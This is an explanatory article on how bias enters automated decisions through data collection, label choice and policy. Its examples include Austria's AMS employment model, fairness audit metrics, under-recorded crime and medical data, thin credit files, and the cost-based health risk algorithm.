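# How bias enters automated decisions through data collection, variable definition and policy

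## How an automated decision is built and what bias means here

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer program makes, or prepares for an official to confirm, by applying a fixed procedure to stored data. Banks use such programs to decide on loans, employers to sort applications, hospitals to pick patients for extra care, and courts to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Most of these programs use statistics. Analysts search the records of past cases for characteristics that went together with a given outcome, then apply the pattern to new people. A person often still signs the decision, but this matters less in practice than in law. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, warns that officials without the time or context to judge a case may simply approve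 what the computer recommends.

Such a program can disadvantage a group without anybody writing a rule against it. In the 1980s, a British medical school with too many applicants built a program to sort them, using its earlier admission files as examples. The program marked down women and people with an immigrant background, apparently because the staff who made the earlier choices had done the same.

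### From event to treatment

Austria's Public Employment Service (AMS) began developing a system in 2016 to estimate each job-seeker's chances of finding work, and it planned to require advisers to use the system from January 2021, according to a 2023 judgment of Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof). *Bias does not equal bias*, a paper in Internet Policy Review, describes the system's design.

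The chain starts when somebody loses a job and either finds another months later or does not. AMS offices record what they learn about this, including the person's case history, age, gender, citizenship, education, disability and childcare duties. A job-seeker who never registers has no record. The records have no entry for "good prospects", so the designers next had to define that variable. They asked whether the person got at least three months of work within seven months, and whether the person got at least six months of work within 24 months, each answered yes or no.

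The model was a logistic regression, a standard formula that adds up weighted characteristics and converts the sum into a probability. Its designers fitted the weights to case histories from 2015 onwards. For each new job-seeker, the formula produced a score, the estimated chance of employment. The entry "female" lowered the score, as did a disability, non-EU citizenship, childcare duties or an age over 50. A decision rule then used the score to sort people into group A (high chances), group B (medium) or group C (low). The last step was the treatment each person received. The AMS meant to concentrate its support on group B and hand group C over to outside agencies, on grounds of efficiency.

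The system never launched nationally because the data protection authority halted it in August 2020. In September 2025, a federal court ruled that the system did not breach data protection law, since advisers could still override the score, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025). VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reported that the AMS had long since deleted the data by then, and that its head ruled out reviving the system.

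The regression in the middle of this chain is ordinary, and a statistician might find nothing wrong with it. But discrimination in the wider society can enter through the choices people make when they collect and store data, define variables, and turn findings into policy. The AMS file had room for only two genders, although Austrian law recognizes more. The success variable was defined as a set number of months in work, so a bad job counted as much as a good one. The finding that group C had poor chances could just as well have justified a policy of giving that group the most help.

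### Proxies and two kinds of error

The outcome of interest is what the decision should be about, such as illness, need, fraud or the ability to do a job. The recorded outcome, or label, is the stored variable that analysts train a model to predict instead. The two rarely match. In *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, Suresh and Guttag (2021) give the example of creditworthiness, which nobody can observe directly, so lenders use a credit score instead. A variable that stands in for something unmeasured is called a proxy. Some input variables, the information a model uses to compute its prediction, are also proxies.

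A proxy does harm when the gap between the outcome it records and the outcome of interest differs between groups, a problem called label bias. Suresh and Guttag imagine a company that judges the quality of work at several factories by counting errors. If managers watch one factory more closely, they will find more errors there whatever the quality of its work, and the figures may then seem to justify watching it even more closely.

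More data will not close such a gap, because it helps only against random error. A clerk who mistypes ages will sometimes enter them too high and sometimes too low, and over thousands of files the mistakes roughly cancel out. Systematic error is in the same direction every time, so it remains. *Bias does not equal bias* illustrates this with a thermometer that hangs too close to a heater. Averaging a thousand readings from it would give a precise temperature that is still too high.

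Two invented stories from Suresh and Guttag show that the right fix for a biased model depends on where the bias comes from. A medical researcher finds that her model misses heart attacks in women more often than in men. She adds more records of women who had heart attacks, and the model improves. A co-worker who is hiring lab technicians trains a model on résumés and people's ratings of them, and sees that it rarely picks women. He adds many more women to the data, and nothing changes. More data helped the first model because it had lacked examples, but the hiring model's labels were ratings that reflected the raters' prejudice, and the added records had the same problem.

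Increasing the size of an unrepresentative sample does not fix it either, though some large projects rely on size. UK Biobank, which runs a health database with more than 500,000 participants, acknowledges that they do not represent the British population, but relies on their number to identify the links between exposures and disease correctly. Geneviève, Martani and colleagues (2020) agree with critics of this view in *Structural racism in precision medicine*, because inferences from very large samples can also be skewed.

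Some systematic errors have no social history behind them, such as those caused by a badly placed thermometer. Others come from structural discrimination, which is disadvantage that laws, institutions and routine practice produce for a group, whether or not anyone intends it. An investigator who looks only for a prejudiced programmer will therefore miss most of it. Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, told the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that unintentional discrimination was the more pressing concern in data-driven hiring because it was both more likely and easier to overlook.

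### Three things that people call bias

*Bias does not equal bias* sorts cases by whether the data fail to match what they should describe and, if so, whether inequality is the reason.

The paper uses "technical bias" to describe data that misrepresent the world for reasons unrelated to inequality. The AMS model used data from before the pandemic, so it would have misjudged the labor market of 2020, when employment in tourism, retail and construction swung sharply. Discrimination did not cause this mismatch, but the harm could still have fallen hardest on precarious workers in those industries. The fix is technical, such as using newer data.

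Data can also misstate the world because of structural inequality ("socio-technical bias"). Dark-skinned women made up only 7.4% and 4.4% of the images in two common test sets for face analysis, so a program could fail badly on them and still score well. A widely used American health program used past spending as a proxy for medical need, which understated the needs of Black patients. Better data or a better label can help if the people making the repair understand how the institution produced the error. The repair can also cause harm. When Google wanted a more balanced set of faces, it and its contractors were accused of targeting homeless Black people for scans.

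Data can also have "societal bias", meaning that they correctly describe an unequal world. Austrian women found work less often than men whose entries were otherwise identical, and the AMS deduction reflected that. The data contain no error to correct, and deleting the gender entry would mainly make the predictions worse. The paper argues instead for changing how the predictions are used, by reading a low score as a diagnosis of the labor market and starting with group C.

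Barocas and Selbst similarly distinguish models that are "not good enough" from models that are "too good". Existing US employment law can in theory deal with faulty models. An accurate model that reproduces a real inequality is much harder to challenge, because the employer can cite its accuracy as a defense.

The boundaries between the three are blurry, as the paper acknowledges. Whether data are biased often depends on the outcome of interest, so that outcome needs to be named first. The AMS files may accurately record who found work but not who could have found it. A police database may count arrests perfectly and still misstate who committed crimes. The typology also relies on anti-discrimination law to determine which inequalities count, so it leaves out poverty, which neither the EU directives nor the main US statutes cover.

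### What a fairness audit counts

A fairness audit tests whether a system's results or errors differ between groups. The auditor sorts people by a group variable, such as recorded race or sex, and compares the counts for each group. Suppose a court uses a tool that flags some defendants as high risk, and the recorded outcome is a new arrest within two years. The numbers in this example are invented.

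| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, arrested again | 36 | 12 |
| Flagged, not arrested again | 24 | 8 |
| Not flagged, arrested again | 4 | 8 |
| Not flagged, not arrested again | 36 | 72 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

The selection rate is the share of a group that the system picks out, here 60% and 20%. Auditors often report the ratio of the lower rate to the higher, which is one third. (An old American rule of thumb for hiring treats a ratio under 80% as a warning sign.)

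The false positive rate is the share of people without a new arrest who were flagged. It is 40% in Group 1 (24 of 60) and 10% in Group 2 (8 of 80). The false negative rate is the share of people with a new arrest who were not flagged. It is 10% in Group 1 (4 of 40) and 40% in Group 2 (8 of 20).

A score is calibrated across groups if people with the same score have the same rate of the outcome in every group. The flag in this example is calibrated because, in both groups, 60% of people with a flag and 10% of those without one had a new arrest.

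So the tool's maker can truthfully call it calibrated even though a defense lawyer could point out that people in Group 1 with no new arrest were four times as likely to be flagged. A similar dispute arose over COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in US courts. In 2016, ProPublica journalists found that Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be labeled higher-risk and then not reoffend. Northpointe, the company behind the score, denied that it was unfair. Zuiderveen Borgesius recounts that the two sides disagreed mainly about which standard of fairness to use.

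No tuning of the tool would have satisfied both. Write *p* for the base rate (the share of a group with the outcome), *v* for the share of flagged people who have the outcome, and *m* for the false negative rate. Counting people then gives

false positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*) / *v* × (1 − *m*)

In the example, *p* is 0.4 in Group 1 and 0.2 in Group 2. If *v* and *m* are the same in both groups, the false positive rates must differ because *p* differs. The exceptions are when base rates are equal or the tool's flags are never wrong. Selection rates must also differ here. If 60% of flagged people and 10% of unflagged people have the outcome in both groups, the group with the higher base rate must have a larger share of its people flagged. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) is the usual reference for the conflict between calibration and equal error rates.

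Specialists disagree about which fairness criterion to give up. *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (Baer, Gilbert and Wells, 2019) concludes that equalized odds, which requires equal false positive and false negative rates across groups, is misleading. Course notes from Carnegie Mellon University describe calibration as a very weak requirement.

All of these measures except the selection rate are also calculated as if the recorded outcome were the truth. If police arrest people in Group 1 more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference between 40 and 20 arrests comes from policing, and a reader could not tell this from the table.

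The law distinguishes between direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as ethnic origin or sex. Indirect discrimination ("disparate impact" in the United States) means that an apparently neutral practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, whatever the intention, unless the practice is objectively justified. In EU law, that justification requires a legitimate aim and means that are appropriate and necessary. Removing the protected characteristic from the data does not rule out discrimination. *Classification*, a chapter in Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* (2022), explains that many features faintly linked to sex or race can together identify a person's sex or race with high accuracy.

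### Three maps of where bias enters

Researchers have made several lists of where a decision can go wrong, which differ mostly in how many of the later stages they cover. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, Barocas and Selbst (2016) examine the steps of data mining, the statistical search for patterns, with US employment law in mind. They identify risks in defining the target, labeling the examples, collecting the data, choosing the features and relying on proxies, and add that an employer could use any of these to hide deliberate discrimination. Zuiderveen Borgesius illustrates the problem of defining the target with a firm that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further out, that definition puts them at a disadvantage however well they work.

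Suresh and Guttag name seven sources of harm. Historical bias is harm from data that accurately describe an unequal world. Representation bias comes from having too few people from some groups in the sample, and measurement bias comes from poor proxies. Aggregation bias arises when one model serves groups that need different ones, and learning bias arises when training choices widen gaps in performance. Evaluation bias comes from testing on unrepresentative data. Deployment bias arises when a system is used for a purpose its designers did not intend, as when judges set the length of a sentence using a score meant to predict reoffending. Suresh and Guttag give no table of remedies because they don't want to suggest that a general set exists.

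The map by Geneviève and colleagues is less detailed but covers more. It marks three points where bias can enter precision medicine, which fits treatment to a patient's genes, environment and habits: the collection of data when patients meet doctors and researchers, the integration of those data into research and software, and the treatments that result and who gets them. The map therefore includes a doctor's poor treatment of a patient before any dataset exists. It also includes the failure to develop some treatments at all, which an audit of a prediction model would not detect. Between 2014 and 2018 the US drug regulator approved two personalized drugs for cystic fibrosis, which mainly affects white people, and none for sickle-cell disease, which mainly affects people of color. Sickle-cell disease is about as severe and is more common in the United States. Geneviève and colleagues attribute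 the difference partly to racism in research and partly to commercial interest.

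## Finding out who is recorded and whose records are kept

An automated decision can draw only on events that somebody wrote down. A burglary that nobody reports leaves nothing for a program to learn from, and neither does an illness that no doctor tests for. Gaps like these would do little harm to a comparison between groups if they were equally common in each. Differential recording means that they are not: the same event is more likely to enter the records for one group than for another. For each group,

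recorded rate = true rate × probability that an event enters the records

A hypothetical benefits office has 10,000 claimants in each of two groups, A and B, and 5% of the claims in each group are wrong. The office randomly selects 1,000 people in A and 2,000 in B to check, and records everyone else's claims as correct.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong claims | 500 | 500 |
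| People checked | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Errors found | 50 | 100 |
| Wrong claims stored as correct | 450 | 400 |
| Recorded error rate | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Errors per check | 5% | 5% |

Groups A and B both have a true error rate of 5%, but a wrong claim has a 10% chance of being recorded in A and a 20% chance in B, so the recorded error rates are 0.5% and 1.0%. An analyst who has only the stored file will conclude that people in B make twice as many errors, and a model trained on it will learn to treat B, or a postcode where many of B live, as double the risk. A fairness audit that uses the same file may not catch this, because a score of 0.5% for everyone in A and 1.0% for everyone in B is perfectly calibrated against the stored outcomes.

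Dividing the number of errors by the number of checks, rather than the number of claimants, gives the true error rate. This works here because the office recorded whom it checked and chose them at random. Most offices check people they suspect, so their error rate per check depends on how accurate those suspicions were. They also know the outcomes only for people whom an earlier decision selected, a problem called selective labels.

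### Police records begin at the stop

Officers see far more people than they stop, and they keep no record of those they let pass. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) showed in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* how these missing records affect research on police violence, which usually compares how often officers use force on the Black and white people they stop.

In a hypothetical example, officers see equal numbers of Black and white pedestrians, and 100 in each group do something that would get anyone stopped. The officers stop them and use force on 20 in each group. They also stop another 100 Black pedestrians for behavior they would ignore in a white person, and use force on 10 of them. According to the records, officers used force in 20% of stops of white people (20 of 100) and 15% of stops of Black people (30 of 200). A researcher could report a bias against white people,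 even though 10 Black people were subjected to force that they would have avoided had they been white.

Knox and colleagues' correction adds back what the extra stops hide. Write *ρ* for the share of minority stops that officers would not have made if the person had been white. Then

discriminatory force per minority stop = (minority force rate − white force rate) + *ρ* × white force rate

In the example *ρ* is one half, so the result is 15% − 20% + 10% = 5%, or 10 of the 200 stops.

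They applied this to about 5 million pedestrian stops that the New York police recorded between 2003 and 2013. The records give almost no information about *ρ*, so Knox and colleagues took it from earlier research. One study had compared stops with the previous year's arrests in each racial group, and its results imply that 32% of stops of Black civilians were discriminatory. Another found that stops turned up evidence of the suspected crime 3.8% of the time for white suspects and 2.5% of the time for Black suspects in similar situations. If discriminatory stops never turned up evidence, they would have to make up 34% of stops of Black people to lower the rate that much (1 − 2.5/3.8). If they sometimes did, the share would have to be larger.

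Officers used force on Black and Hispanic civilians 779,894 times in those years. The conventional method attributes about 10% of these cases, or roughly 75,000, to discrimination. With the correction, the figure rises to 39%, or roughly 307,000 cases.

The size of that correction is less certain than its direction. Both estimates of *ρ* come from police data, though Knox and colleagues regard 32% as conservative because earlier arrests probably reflect discrimination too. To allow comparison with the study they were re-analyzing, they also accepted its assumption that its controls made Black and white encounters comparable. A *Corrigendum* (2026) disclosed that one table had used a *ρ* of 0.35 for Black civilians instead of the 0.32 stated in the article. The corrected numbers differ slightly, but the conclusions do not change.

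Police can also record things that never happened. The simple formula has no place for this, so it needs a second term:

recorded rate = true rate × chance of recording a real event + (1 − true rate) × chance of recording a false one

When an event is rare, false records can make up a large share of all records of it. If 1% of people commit an offense and 1% of innocent people acquire a false record of it, about half the records are false, even if the police catch every offender.

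*Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019) describes both kinds of distortion in New York. Police commanders were under pressure to report falling crime, and some went to crime scenes and persuaded victims not to file complaints. Some officers planted drugs on innocent people to meet arrest quotas.

Predictive policing programs forecast where crime will occur or who will be involved. Richardson and colleagues examined 13 US jurisdictions that had used or developed such programs while under government investigation or court-monitored agreements over corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal police practices. In nine of them, police data from the period of misconduct was available to the forecasting system, though this does not establish that all nine systems used it. In Chicago, the data went directly into the city's system. In Maricopa County, Arizona, the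 authorities had published too little about their systems for anyone to judge.

### Crimes that victims do not report

The police rely on the public to report most crimes. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) divides recording into two steps. Somebody has to report the crime, and the police have to enter it in their database. The probability that a crime is recorded is the product of the probabilities of these two steps. If half of victims report a crime and the police enter 80% of the reports, 40% of the crimes are recorded.

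Groups can be left out of police records at different steps. The paper cites research in Kensington, where the police tended to reject complaints from white working-class residents, while people in racially mixed communities were less willing to complain. A campaign to encourage reporting would do little for the first group. Researchers can seldom separate the two steps because the necessary information is almost impossible to get from local police.

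Reporting also depends on the crime. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) cites US survey figures from 2018 in which victims or others reported 63% of robberies to the police but only 25% of rapes and sexual assaults. Disadvantaged groups do not always report less. One study found that 44% of assaults were reported when both victim and offender were Black, compared with 25% to 33% for other racial pairings. Research has linked neighborhood poverty to the reporting of simple assault but not of robbery.

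Akpinar and colleagues studied how such differences affect a crime forecast. They used a 2014 survey of about 10,000 residents of Bogotá, one of the few that give reporting rates for each district of a city. Depending on the district, between 5% and 18% of residents had been victims of a crime in the half-year, and between 13% and 33% of victims had gone to the police. The district of Usaquén had the highest victimization rate (18%) and the lowest reporting rate (13%). In Kennedy, 13% of residents had been victims and 28% of victims had reported the crime. Multiplying the two rates gives recorded rates of 2.3% for Usaquén and 3.6% for Kennedy, so police records would show more crime per resident in Kennedy even though fewer of its residents were victims, as a share of the population.

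The researchers simulated six years of crime from these figures, removed the unreported crimes and trained a type of forecasting model that police forces use. Each day the model picked as hot spots the 50 one-square-kilometer cells where it expected the most crime, about 6% of the city. On average, it predicted only 20.4% of the true number of hot spots in Usaquén, but 126.1% in Kennedy. A cell in Rafael Uribe Uribe, another district with little reporting, needed 2.7 times as much real crime as a cell in Kennedy for the model to select it.

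Vendors of forecasting software have defended their products by saying that they use victims' reports, not arrests. The simulation is a good answer to that defense because its model used no arrests either. But it is still a simulation, and its conditions favored the software. The model had the same mathematical form as the process that generated the crimes, whereas forecasts for real cities would have additional errors.

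### Patients without tests and studies without participants

A diagnosis enters a medical record only after somebody looks for the disease. *In medicine, how do we machine learn anything real?* (Ghassemi and Nsoesie, 2022) cites a 1999 experiment in which doctors were less likely to recommend cardiac catheterization, a test for blocked heart arteries, for Black patients than for white patients with equivalent files. The rates in the original study were about 85% and 91%, a moderate gap. But if both groups had the same amount of disease and every recommendation led to a test, Black patients would have about 7% fewer recorded blockages. A program that treats a missing diagnosis as good health would then rate Black patients as healthier than white patients.

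Treatment records have a similar weakness. Geneviève and colleagues mention a study in which the same physicians prescribed fewer antibiotics to Black children than to white children. An analyst who used prescriptions as a sign of infection would count fewer infections among the Black children. Some of the white children may have received antibiotics they did not need, and the analyst could not tell from prescription records alone which group the doctors treated correctly.

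Research databases depend on who enrolls. In 2009, 96% of participants in genome-wide association studies, which search the whole genome for variants linked to a disease, were of European ancestry. By 2016 the share had fallen to 81%. Geneviève and colleagues give the total number of samples as 1.7 million in 2009 and 35 million in 2016, so samples from people of other ancestries rose roughly a hundredfold, from about 70,000 to more than 6 million. Both percentages are now old, but they show how a large increase in numbers can still leave the proportions badly skewed. The shortage affects individual patients because a laboratory that finds an unusual variant in a patient's gene needs data from people of similar ancestry to tell whether the variant is harmful or merely common in that population.

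A review of enrollment decisions by more than 70,000 people found no significant difference between ethnic and racial groups in their willingness to take part in medical studies. This is evidence against the popular explanation that low enrollment comes from distrust of medicine, although that distrust has a real history. The review suggested that study design and limited access were more likely causes. If so, recruiters should spend less effort on persuading people and more on choosing where to hold studies and whom to invite.

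### Blanks that look like zeros

The way an institution stores existing records can introduce new gaps. These gaps are worst for an analyst when a missing entry looks like a real one. US government agencies hold medical claims for people on public insurance such as Medicaid, the program for people with low incomes, but usually not for people with private insurance. A parent who saw a publicly funded therapist ten times has a 10 in the county's file. A parent who paid privately for the same ten visits has a 0, and so does a parent who never went.

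This is the main complaint against the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced in 2016 to score reports of suspected child abuse and neglect. The political scientist Virginia Eubanks argued in 2018 that the tool unfairly targets low-income families because it relies on data that the county collects only on users of public services. In its defense, the county has stressed that call screeners use the score as advice and decide themselves whether to investigate. Their role affects how much harm a bad score can do, but it does not answer the complaint about the data, because a screener who sees only the score cannot tell which families' histories are incomplete.

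Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova (2024), in *The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness*, tested the mechanism on birth records from a US county. They imitated a different Allegheny program, Hello Baby, which predicts whether child protection services will remove a newborn from its family within three years. They trained one model on the original data and another on the same data with the behavioral health entries of all mothers without Medicaid set to zero. The second model selected families on Medicaid about 10% more often. The true effect of missing private records could be larger, because many were already missing from the original data.

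The result supports Eubanks's argument but doesn't prove it for the screening tool, which predicts a different outcome from different inputs. The consequences of selection also matter. Hello Baby offers families voluntary help, so over-selection there may be an advantage, but the same reasoning doesn't apply to an investigation for neglect.

The usual methods for handling missing data work poorly here because the data don't show which zeros are false. When Akpinar and colleagues dropped the behavioral health entries, the gap between families with and without Medicaid reversed, and the model selected more Black families at most of the cut-offs they considered realistic. In another experiment, they hid some prior offenses in the data behind the COMPAS dispute and then replaced zeros with statistical estimates, which gave a criminal history to many people who had no prior offenses. Correcting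 each group according to an estimate of how much is missing worked better, with little loss of accuracy, but the researchers have not yet tried this in a working public system.

### Thin credit files

Credit records have the opposite slant, since the people with the fullest files are those who have already borrowed. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, linked the credit reports of 50 million US consumers to data on their mortgages, income and ethnicity. They found that, for minority or low-income applicants, a widely used credit score was 7% to 9% worse at ranking those who later defaulted below those who did not.

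Lenders do not observe whether rejected applicants would have repaid, which is another example of the selective labels problem. Blattner and Nelson got around this by looking at how rejected applicants handled other debts, such as car loans.

They then tested whether the gap came from the model or from the credit files. Neither training separate models for each group nor giving minority borrowers more weight narrowed it much. Differences in the files, such as fewer loans, shorter histories and past defaults, explained about half of it. Stanford HAI, the university's AI research institute, adds in an account of the study that people with thin files and one or two blemishes were especially hard to assess. A late payment is harder to interpret when the file records only two payments than when it records forty. Much of the remaining gap seemed to come from defaults that are harder to foresee,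 for instance because some groups' incomes are more exposed to recessions.

A less precise credit score can hurt a group even if it is right on average, because the group's good borrowers are harder to identify. Blattner and Nelson estimated that making scores equally precise for all groups would cut the gap in mortgage approvals by up to half. Nearly half of the extra approvals for minority applicants would go to people whom it had been inefficient to reject.

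Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, are more hopeful about better models. For young, low-income and minority borrowers, their machine-learning model predicted default more accurately than a widely used score because it handled low-quality data better. Both findings can hold, since a model may help everyone with a poor file and still work better for people with good files. But Albanesi and Vamossy's result counts against Blattner and Nelson's stronger claim that more advanced prediction technology cannot fix the problem. A lender should probably try the better model first, then see how much of the gap remains.

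### Race entries, retention and deletion

An auditor who wants to compare groups needs to know who belongs to which, but the entries that record this are often wrong or missing. *Role and Use of Race in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models* (Were, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that race and ethnicity entries in US administrative databases are more often wrong for non-White patients. The share of missing entries can also differ widely between groups in the same dataset.

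Police records of race are also unreliable. Depending on the place, an entry may come from the person, another state record or an officer's judgment of the person's appearance, according to *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2020). The race recorded for one person can differ between records within a single jurisdiction. Hanna and colleagues asked one of the ProPublica journalists how Broward County, Florida, had classified defendants by race in the COMPAS data, and he did not know.

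Recording patients' race incorrectly can make a disparity look smaller. Suppose a system makes errors on 40% of 1,000 Black patients and 10% of 1,000 white patients, and a hospital has wrongly recorded 200 of the Black patients as white. If the error rate for those 200 is also 40%, the rate among patients recorded as white rises to 15%, and the measured gap shrinks from 30 points to 25. Analysts sometimes infer missing race data from names and addresses, which introduces other errors.

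Rules on how long to keep records can distort even a carefully collected file. Suppose an office checks 1,000 people a year at random in each of two districts, and 5% of claims in both are wrong. It keeps confirmed errors for ten years but deletes clean results after two. In a district where checks began ten years ago, the file holds 500 errors and 1,900 clean results, an apparent error rate of 21%. Where checks began two years ago, it holds 100 errors and 1,900 clean results, a rate of 5%. The same retention rule applies in both districts, but it greatly inflates the apparent error rate in the one with the longer history of checks.

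Institutions also keep records they perhaps should not. Richardson and colleagues point out that US courts order police departments to end unlawful practices but pay little attention to the data those practices produced. The AMS did delete its data, which protected job-seekers' privacy but means that nobody can now test the Austrian system on those files.

Sometimes a government removes a variable needed for a comparison. In January 2025 a US presidential order told federal agencies to stop asking for gender identity on their forms. The Bureau of Justice Statistics then moved to drop the question from the National Crime Victimization Survey, the main source on unreported crime in the US. Without it, the survey cannot measure whether transgender victims report crimes less often than others. In the same period, health authorities took datasets offline, including a large survey of teenagers,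 and restored material after a federal judge ordered them to in February.

Adding a category can also break comparisons over time. The US government recently introduced "Middle Eastern or North African" as a separate category. Many of the people it describes would previously have been recorded as white, so an analyst cannot compare the white group before and after the change without adjusting for it.

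### Ways to look for what is missing

The easiest check is to count blanks by group, which an analyst can do in an afternoon. The count can show, for example, that a clinic has no blood pressure reading for 10% of one group and 30% of another. It misses false zeros and people who have no file. People whose race entry is blank can't be assigned to a group.

A more elaborate approach looks for places with unusual records. Valverde-Rebaza, Pérez-Collado and colleagues (2026), in *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting*, divided Mexico City into 1,058 areas and used 1.8 million crime records to find areas with similar patterns by hour, week and type of crime. They then flagged areas whose reporting differed from that of their closest matches. The ranking barely changed when they varied the number of matches, which suggests that the method is stable.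 But Valverde-Rebaza and colleagues say that, without outside evidence, the method cannot show that the flagged areas under-report, since an unusual pattern may come from a nightlife district or a new police station. The method also picks the matches from the same records it is checking, so if all poor areas under-report in the same way, they will match one another and none will be flagged.

Duplicate reports give more direct evidence of how often residents report problems. Suppose city inspectors find 200 broken streetlights in a neighborhood, and residents had already reported 60 of them. Residents then seem to report about 30% of broken lights, so if they reported 300 in total, the neighborhood probably has about 1,000. Repeating the calculation elsewhere gives a reporting rate for each neighborhood. The calculation assumes that inspectors are no more likely to find the lights that residents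 report than other broken lights. In practice, both tend to notice lights on busy streets, which makes the estimated reporting rate too high and the estimated number of broken lights too low. The method also can't detect problems that neither residents nor inspectors would ever notice.

Independent surveys ask people what happened to them instead of relying on the institution's files, but they are usually too small to give local estimates. The US victimization survey covers about 95,000 households, yet its published reporting rates cover only the country as a whole and urban, suburban and rural areas, so they don't help someone auditing a system in one city. Even Bogotá's district figures were too coarse. When Akpinar and colleagues divided each forecast by the district's reporting rate, the model identified roughly the right number of hot spots in many districts but not necessarily the right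 cells. Fixing that would take separate surveys in hundreds of small areas. Surveys also record victims by where they live, although many crimes happen elsewhere, and people who avoid the police may avoid interviewers too.

For police stops, Knox and colleagues suggest traffic cameras or body cameras as the independent source. The footage could be used to count everyone officers encountered, by race, which stop records don't show. Someone would still have to judge each person's race from the footage, and cameras rarely cover a whole city.

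Random checks come closest to measuring the true rate, as in the benefits office, because people aren't selected on suspicion. They are expensive because a precise estimate requires many of them. With 50 errors in 1,000 checks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3.8% to 6.5%. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference between a group with 5% errors and one with 6%, an office would need about 8,000 checks in each. Staff must also apply the same standard to everyone, which an office can test by having a second person review some files without knowing the claimant's group. A random sample of claimants still leaves out anyone who didn't claim, including people who were entitled to a benefit but gave up on the application form.

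## Choosing the outcome to predict

Even with complete records, somebody has to decide which recorded outcome a model should predict. Many US hospitals and insurers run high-risk care management programs, which give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. The programs are expensive, so the organizations want to enroll the patients who would benefit most. No database records this benefit, because it is the difference between a patient's health with the program and the same patient's health without it, and nobody can observe both.

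The software for these programs is meant to find the patients who will benefit most. Its developers usually assume that these are the patients who need the most care, and they measure need by how much a patient's care will cost in the coming year. They can then predict cost instead of estimating how much a program would help each patient, which is a harder question about cause and effect.

Several parties share responsibility for the choice of outcome. The hospital sets the aim, the software company picks the label, and insurers' billing systems determine which labels are available. Insurers record spending for every patient, and Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* calls it a common benchmark for medical need. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms in 2016, it also judged them by how well they predicted cost.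 A model trained to predict illness would probably have done worse in that comparison.

### How a perfect prediction can be wrong

Label bias can be written as a formula. Let *Y* be the outcome of interest, *L* the recorded outcome, and *b* a shift that depends on the person's group *g*. Then

*L* = *Y* + *b*<sub>g</sub> + random error

The random error averages to zero, so a model that predicts *L* as well as possible will give *Y* + *b*<sub>g</sub> on average, which differs from *Y* by the shift *b*<sub>g</sub>. If a person from group 1 and a person from group 2 have the same score *s*, their expected true outcomes are *s* − *b*<sub>1</sub> and *s* − *b*<sub>2</sub>.

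Suppose a hospital scores patients' need for care from 0 to 100, and its records understate need by 10 points in group 1 but are correct in group 2. A score of 60 then means a need of 70 in group 1 and 60 in group 2. If the hospital admits everyone who scores at least 60, it will turn away a patient in group 1 whose true need is 65, because that patient scores 55.

A shift that is the same in both groups does not change the ranking, so a program with a fixed number of places would still choose the right people, but one with a fixed cut-off could admit too many or too few.

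Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, argue that bias from predicting the wrong outcome is harder to detect than other kinds. The usual accuracy tests treat the label *L* as the truth, so an auditor needs separate evidence about the intended outcome *Y* to find the error.

### The health-cost algorithm

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had such evidence for one of the most widely used commercial risk scores. By industry estimates, tools of this type are applied to about 200 million people in the United States each year. The researchers obtained the algorithm's scores, inputs and label through work with a large academic hospital, along with patients' diagnoses, laboratory results and insurance claims. Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients from 2013 to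 2015, all insured.

The algorithm used one year's insurance claims to predict total medical spending the next year. Race was not an input. The hospital automatically identified patients for its program if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The researchers compared the health of Black and white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia.

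The algorithm predicted patients' health care spending well, as it was designed to do. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The score was therefore close to calibrated for spending, and an auditor who compared predicted with actual costs would have found little wrong.

Both results were possible because the hospital's Black patients generated less spending than equally ill white patients. The difference, which is the shift in the formula, was $1,801 a year for patients with the same number of chronic illnesses and $1,144 for patients with the same specific illnesses. Leaving race out of the inputs did not remove this shift, because the previous year's claims already reflected the lower spending.

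Lack of insurance cannot explain the gap, because everyone in the sample was insured. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients find it harder to get to a clinic or take time off work, and that Black patients' experiences with doctors also matter. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or white doctors. Those who saw a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care.

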